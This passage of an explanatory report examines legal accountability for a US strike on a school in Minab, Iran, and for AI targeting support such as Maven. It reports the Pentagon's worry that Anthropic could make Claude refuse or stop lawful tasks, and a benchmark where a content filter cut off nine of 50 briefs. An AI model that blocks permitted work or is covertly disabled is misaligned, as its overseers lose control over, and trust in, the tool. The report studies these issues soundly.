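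In February 2024, US strikes in Iraq hit targets that Maven had helped to identify, according to Central Command's chief technology officer. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Maven may not have mislabeled anything, since a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill a bystander.

### Is there evidence that Maven reduces harm?

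In 2020, US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in an airstrike in April 2018. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command had initially said this strike killed no civilians and took a year to correct the statement. According to a later article in The Intercept (2020), the command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but the command acknowledged none of them.

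Local allegations can also be wrong about who was a civilian or which country carried out the attack. Even if the official count were complete, it wouldn't show that Maven reduced harm, because both deaths came after Maven arrived. Africa Command has since paused its casualty estimates, so the question can't be settled with newer official figures.

Software could plausibly prevent some mistakes. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with a public map might flag a site for a person to review. Palantir's new functions may help in a similar way. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. He also warned that a military can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI.

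After Minab, the US military was slow to make that assessment. As of early July, it had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, according to CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command had also restricted access to the independent inquiry's interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. One source said the intelligence review couldn't run alongside the inquiry, but the inquiry had submitted its findings in April.

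## Who answers when a recommendation is wrong

Even a complete account of how the school in Minab got onto a target list wouldn't settle who has to answer for the strike. A state can owe reparations, a court can convict a person, an armed force can discipline its members, and victims can sue a supplier. Each requires different proof, and a machine's advice affects each differently.

| Kind of answerability | What someone must prove | Effect of a machine's advice |
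|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke a rule that binds the state | Small, because a state answers for its forces whatever advice they followed |
| Criminal guilt | A particular person committed a crime with the required state of mind | It can support a claim of honest mistake, or disprove one if the screen showed a warning |
| Military discipline | A particular person neglected a duty | It depends on whether orders told that person to check the advice |
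| Supplier's liability | A defect or broken promise caused the harm, and no immunity applies | It depends on the contract and on what the supplier knew |

After the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, no court convicted anyone and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system, but a US appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. In 1996, the US did agree to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims to settle a case at the International Court of Justice, without admitting legal liability.

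### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States never joined the protocol, but *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) notes that the country doesn't dispute that the duty to take precautions applies to all armed conflicts as customary law. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law requires more of a headquarters with weeks to plan than of a patrol under fire.

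Software can make more checks feasible. If a program can compare a target list with recent images and public maps in minutes, a staff has little excuse for not running it. Lack of time is a weak defense if the commander chose the date of the attack and the number of targets.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that failing to configure targeting software for recent data itself breaches this duty. Bo says such platforms have functions that flag the age of data. Bloomberg later reported that Palantir added checks for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike. Both accounts may be right, since displaying a date is much simpler than detecting that a record contradicts a photograph. Investigators would need the settings from the day of the strike to know which functions were available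 and switched on.

The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* explains that the law presumes a site is civilian if there is doubt about it. This presumption protects a school only if somebody doubts that it is a military site. An entry that reads "naval facility" gives an officer no reason for doubt, but adding "last checked in 2013" should make the officer ask for a new image.

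Rona, a law professor who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, thinks the Minab strike almost certainly breached the duty of precaution. If so, the US owes reparations even if no individual is guilty. These can include compensation, and the Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) also mentions rebuilding schools. The main obstacle is enforcement, because an international court needs jurisdiction to hear a case against the US.

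### When a mistake becomes a crime

Criminal guilt also depends on what a person knew and intended. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a building that turns out to be a clinic. If the officer knew it was a clinic, the attack was intentional. If the officer recognized a serious chance that it was a clinic and still ordered the strike, the attack was reckless. If the officer never considered the possibility but a careful officer would have, the attack was negligent.

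Negligence generally isn't enough for a war crime, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Human Rights Watch brought up the recklessness standard with the US defense secretary after the 2015 strike that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) examines whether the claim that recklessness is enough under customary law deserves its wide acceptance.

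A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, but Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo considers the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people who chose the target either intended such an attack or accepted the risk. This conclusion goes further than the public evidence. The analyst who noticed changes at the site apparently never reached the commanders, and no published account shows that anyone who approved the strike suspected there was a school there.

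In such a case, an officer who relied on a recommendation that came without a warning can more easily claim an honest mistake. But if the screen showed that the record was seven years old and the officer clicked past the warning, a prosecutor has evidence that the officer knew of a risk. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before Minab could therefore matter more in court than whether Maven recommended the school.

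Command responsibility makes commanders guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits software badly because a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, and if the staff made an honest mistake, there may be no underlying crime. Commanders can still be guilty because of their own decisions. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike face more legal risk than those who fired the missiles, who would be guilty only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful. A prosecutor would have to show that a policy changed the rules of engagement and that this change led to the strike.

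Rona also argues that failing to take precautions is a crime under US law. The War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings, including those dedicated to religion, science or charity. Schools aren't on the list, so his argument depends on interpreting it to include them, which a defense lawyer would contest. If he is right, a future administration could still prosecute, because no time limit applies to war crimes that result in death. The International Criminal Court currently has no jurisdiction because neither the US nor Iran is a member.

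### The UN finding on Minab

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on September 17, 2026. In paragraph 126, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US committed a war crime by carrying out an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. The mission also noted that the US hadn't answered its requests for information or fully disclosed the results of the US inquiry.

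The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video for its report, which also covers Iran's violent crackdown on protesters, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It attributed the Minab strike to the US partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, citing survivors who said missiles struck it twice.

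The UN mission relied on recklessness for the mental element. It concluded that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission pointed to statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissing practices meant to protect civilians.

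There is a strong case that the US was responsible and failed to verify the target. The case for a war crime is weaker because the mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. General statements by leaders are poor evidence of what the people who approved this target knew. "Indiscriminate" also poorly describes a precise strike on a chosen building, and Rona notes that the charge normally applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit.

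The mission reports that the US relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg spoke instead of an old database entry. If both accounts are true, someone had a recent reason to look at the site again, which would make the failure to notice the school harder to excuse.

Some lawyers who are critical of the US also found the mission's reasoning thin. The Opinio Juris article calls the analysis unconvincing, although its author does not doubt that the US, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The finding isn't binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal conviction requires.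 The State Department said it gives the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

### Discipline and lawsuits

An armed force can punish carelessness that isn't a war crime. Under US military law, dereliction of duty includes neglect. A prosecutor must show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it considered the errors unintentional.

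With decision-support software, it is often difficult to show that the duty existed. If no order required staff to check the age of a record, and they were trained to trust the system, it is hard to accuse them of neglect. A written rule such as "nobody may approve a target whose record is more than a year old without a new image" would make the duty clear.

Suing a supplier is much harder. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker had warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. For targeting software, a court might therefore ask whether the contract required a check for outdated records and whether the supplier knew that users wrongly assumed such a check existed.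 A victim who won on both points could still lose because the harm happened in combat, as the families of the Iran Air passengers did.

Those obstacles don't apply when the government sues a supplier for breach of contract. But if the contract makes the government responsible for the data, as Palantir's denial suggests, a recommendation based on an old record may not be a breach.

### One wrong recommendation and eight people

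Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a clinic three years ago. The planning software recommends a strike, the commander approves it, and patients die. Eight people could have prevented this:

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Recent images showed ambulances at the gate | Sent a correction to the database owner |
| Database owner | Thousands of entries were years old | Marked old entries as unverified |
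| Developer | The ranking algorithm ignored a record's age | Added an age limit |
| Integrator | The analyst's notes didn't reach the database | Connected the two systems or warned users |
| Tester | No test had included outdated records | Planted some, or reported the gap |
| Staff officer | The recommendation came without a recent image | Asked for one |
| Legal adviser | The file described a barracks | Asked when someone had last checked |
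| Commander | The staff had 90 seconds per target | Shortened the list or delayed the attack |

Together, they knew enough to save the clinic, but the analyst, who had the best evidence, didn't know about the planned strike, and the commander didn't know about the ambulances. Criminal law generally doesn't combine different people's knowledge into one guilty mind, so a court might well convict nobody. The state can still be responsible, because all the soldiers and officials act on its behalf.

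The result could change if the commander had seen a warning. Suppose the screen marks 40 targets as outdated, and the commander approves them all, knowing that about 10 percent of such records describe buildings that are now civilian. Each target carries only a 10 percent risk, but if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one building is civilian is about 98.5 percent. A court may therefore find a moderate risk if it looks only at the strike on the clinic, but it would find near certainty that a civilian building was included if it looks at the decision to approve the whole list.

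### Does the commander's decision settle it?

The US military says that humans make the final decision and commanders remain responsible. In 2019, states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN similarly agreed that accountability can't pass to machines. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens go further and propose that a senior officer could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance, as a condition of the job. The best argument for this view is that commanders will demand better checks if they know that "the software recommended it" is no defense.

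The main objection is that accepting responsibility doesn't give anyone the means to prevent a mistake. The commander in the example couldn't have seen the ambulances on any screen. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The objection is weaker if the commander also chose the pace of the attack.

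Others argue that such systems leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. As Drinkall notes, the term "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that keep learning after their makers finish building them. He argued that people can't fairly answer for behavior they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Rona, writing about AI in targeting, argues that people who don't expect to answer for mistakes have less reason to avoid them.

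Matthias's argument applies better to an AI agent whose behavior changes through memory than to an old database entry. In the clinic example, an investigator could trace every failure to an ordinary human cause, but each person's share seems too small to punish. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several kinds of responsibility gap, including one in guilt and one in public accountability. An armed force may have no guilty individual to punish and still owe the victims' families a full explanation.

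A third view is that the institution that fielded the tool should answer, because only the institution could have connected the databases, hired enough reviewers and set a slower pace. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations of the law of war even if no individual had been found guilty.

Critics can reply that taxpayers would pay, so the officials who chose the tool might lose nothing. The families of the Iran Air victims waited almost eight years for a settlement, and a payment that slow is a weak deterrent. For a mistake like the one in the clinic example, the institution should still answer first, because it controlled most of the causes. That doesn't excuse a commander who ignores a warning or an analyst who skips a required report, but discipline is better suited to those failures.

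### Does decision support need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The US isn't bound by this article but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Its stricter approval process for autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover tools that require a person to order the strike.

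On a narrow reading of Article 36, software that only gives advice needs no review because it injures nobody, and requiring one might oblige states to review every map and weather forecast. On a broader reading, software that picks targets and ranks ways to strike them changes how a force fights, so it is part of a means or method of warfare. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems on this basis. States could sensibly require review when a wrong output could lead to an attack on civilians without confirmation from another source. This test would cover target recommendations but exclude most weather forecasts.

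The International Committee of the Red Cross says that AI should support human decision-makers, not replace them. Under its 2006 guide, a legal review of a weapon also covers how forces intend to use it, which arguably includes the software that chooses the target. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A nonbinding US-led political declaration of 2023 recommends steps "such as legal reviews" for military AI in general. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending endorsed principles for military AI, but the US and China did not. None of these texts settles whether Article 36 covers decision support.

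Even a mandatory review might achieve little if reviewers checked only whether a tool can be used lawfully. Maven would easily pass, since people can use it to find real military targets. A more useful review would set conditions, such as barring the software from recommending a building as a target without a recent image. Reviewers would also have to repeat the review after major changes, such as replacing Claude with another model.

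### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use their software. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and in September demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. It was the first US company to receive this label publicly, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

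The Pentagon's strongest argument is about reliability. The Justice Department said Anthropic's restrictions could leave commanders unsure how they may use Claude and could disable military systems during an operation. An army can't easily plan around a tool that might not carry out a lawful order. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off nine of 50 briefs by one Claude model, which gives this worry some support. But testers can find such failures before a unit depends on the tool. The government also says it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

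Anthropic argues that the government punished it for those views and denied it a fair chance to respond. It also contends that the law targets hostile foreign actors who sabotage military systems, not an American contractor that openly states what its product won't do. The Pentagon can buy from someone else if it dislikes such terms. The designation went further by barring other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

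The courts have split over the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under one of the laws violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it from performing authorized tasks. It held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

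Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

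Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented a strike like the one in Minab, where people made the decision with support from software. But the dispute over those limits affects who should answer for such strikes. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". If the Pentagon has full control over how it uses a model, it has a weaker case for blaming the supplier when that use goes wrong.

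### Records an inquiry needs

An inquiry can assign responsibility only if it can reconstruct what people saw at the time. Bo warns that AI may make this harder because such systems are difficult to explain and audit. Running a language model again doesn't solve the problem, since it may give a different answer, and the supplier may have changed it in the meantime. The system therefore has to save the following records when it makes the recommendation:

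| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each source, its date and when someone last checked it | Whether the staff relied on outdated information |
| Software and model versions, settings, instructions and full output | Whether the tool worked as specified and which checks were on |
| All options shown, with their rankings and the reasons people rejected any | Whether the staff considered a safer plan |
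| Warnings, and who dismissed them | Who knew about a risk |
| Time spent on each review, and which documents the reviewer opened | Whether anyone could have checked the recommendation properly |
| Who approved each step, and under what authority | Who had a duty to act |

In the clinic example, these records would show that the analyst's note existed, that it never reached the commander, and that the legal adviser saw only the word "barracks". Without the records, investigators would have to rely on the memories of eight people, each with a reason to stress someone else's part.

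Bo mentions blockchain-based audit trails, which make it hard to alter a record unnoticed. A simpler log with copies held by an independent office could do the same. Neither can show that an entry was true when it was made. A short review time is evidence that an officer rushed, but a long one is weaker evidence of care, because an officer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

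The unit and the supplier shouldn't be the only ones who hold the records, because both have an interest in the result. A Senate bill would partly address this by covering incident reports from large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Investigators also need access, which secrecy can prevent even when the records are complete. The Hindustan Times reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had hit the school in Minab. The UN mission still received no answers to its questions.

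Investigators can easily overlook records of rejected targets. If a staff rejected 30 of 1,000 recommendations because the data were old, its members knew about the problem, and investigators can ask why they approved another recommendation that also relied on old data. Investigators should ask whether anyone was checking the recommendations if the staff rejected none.
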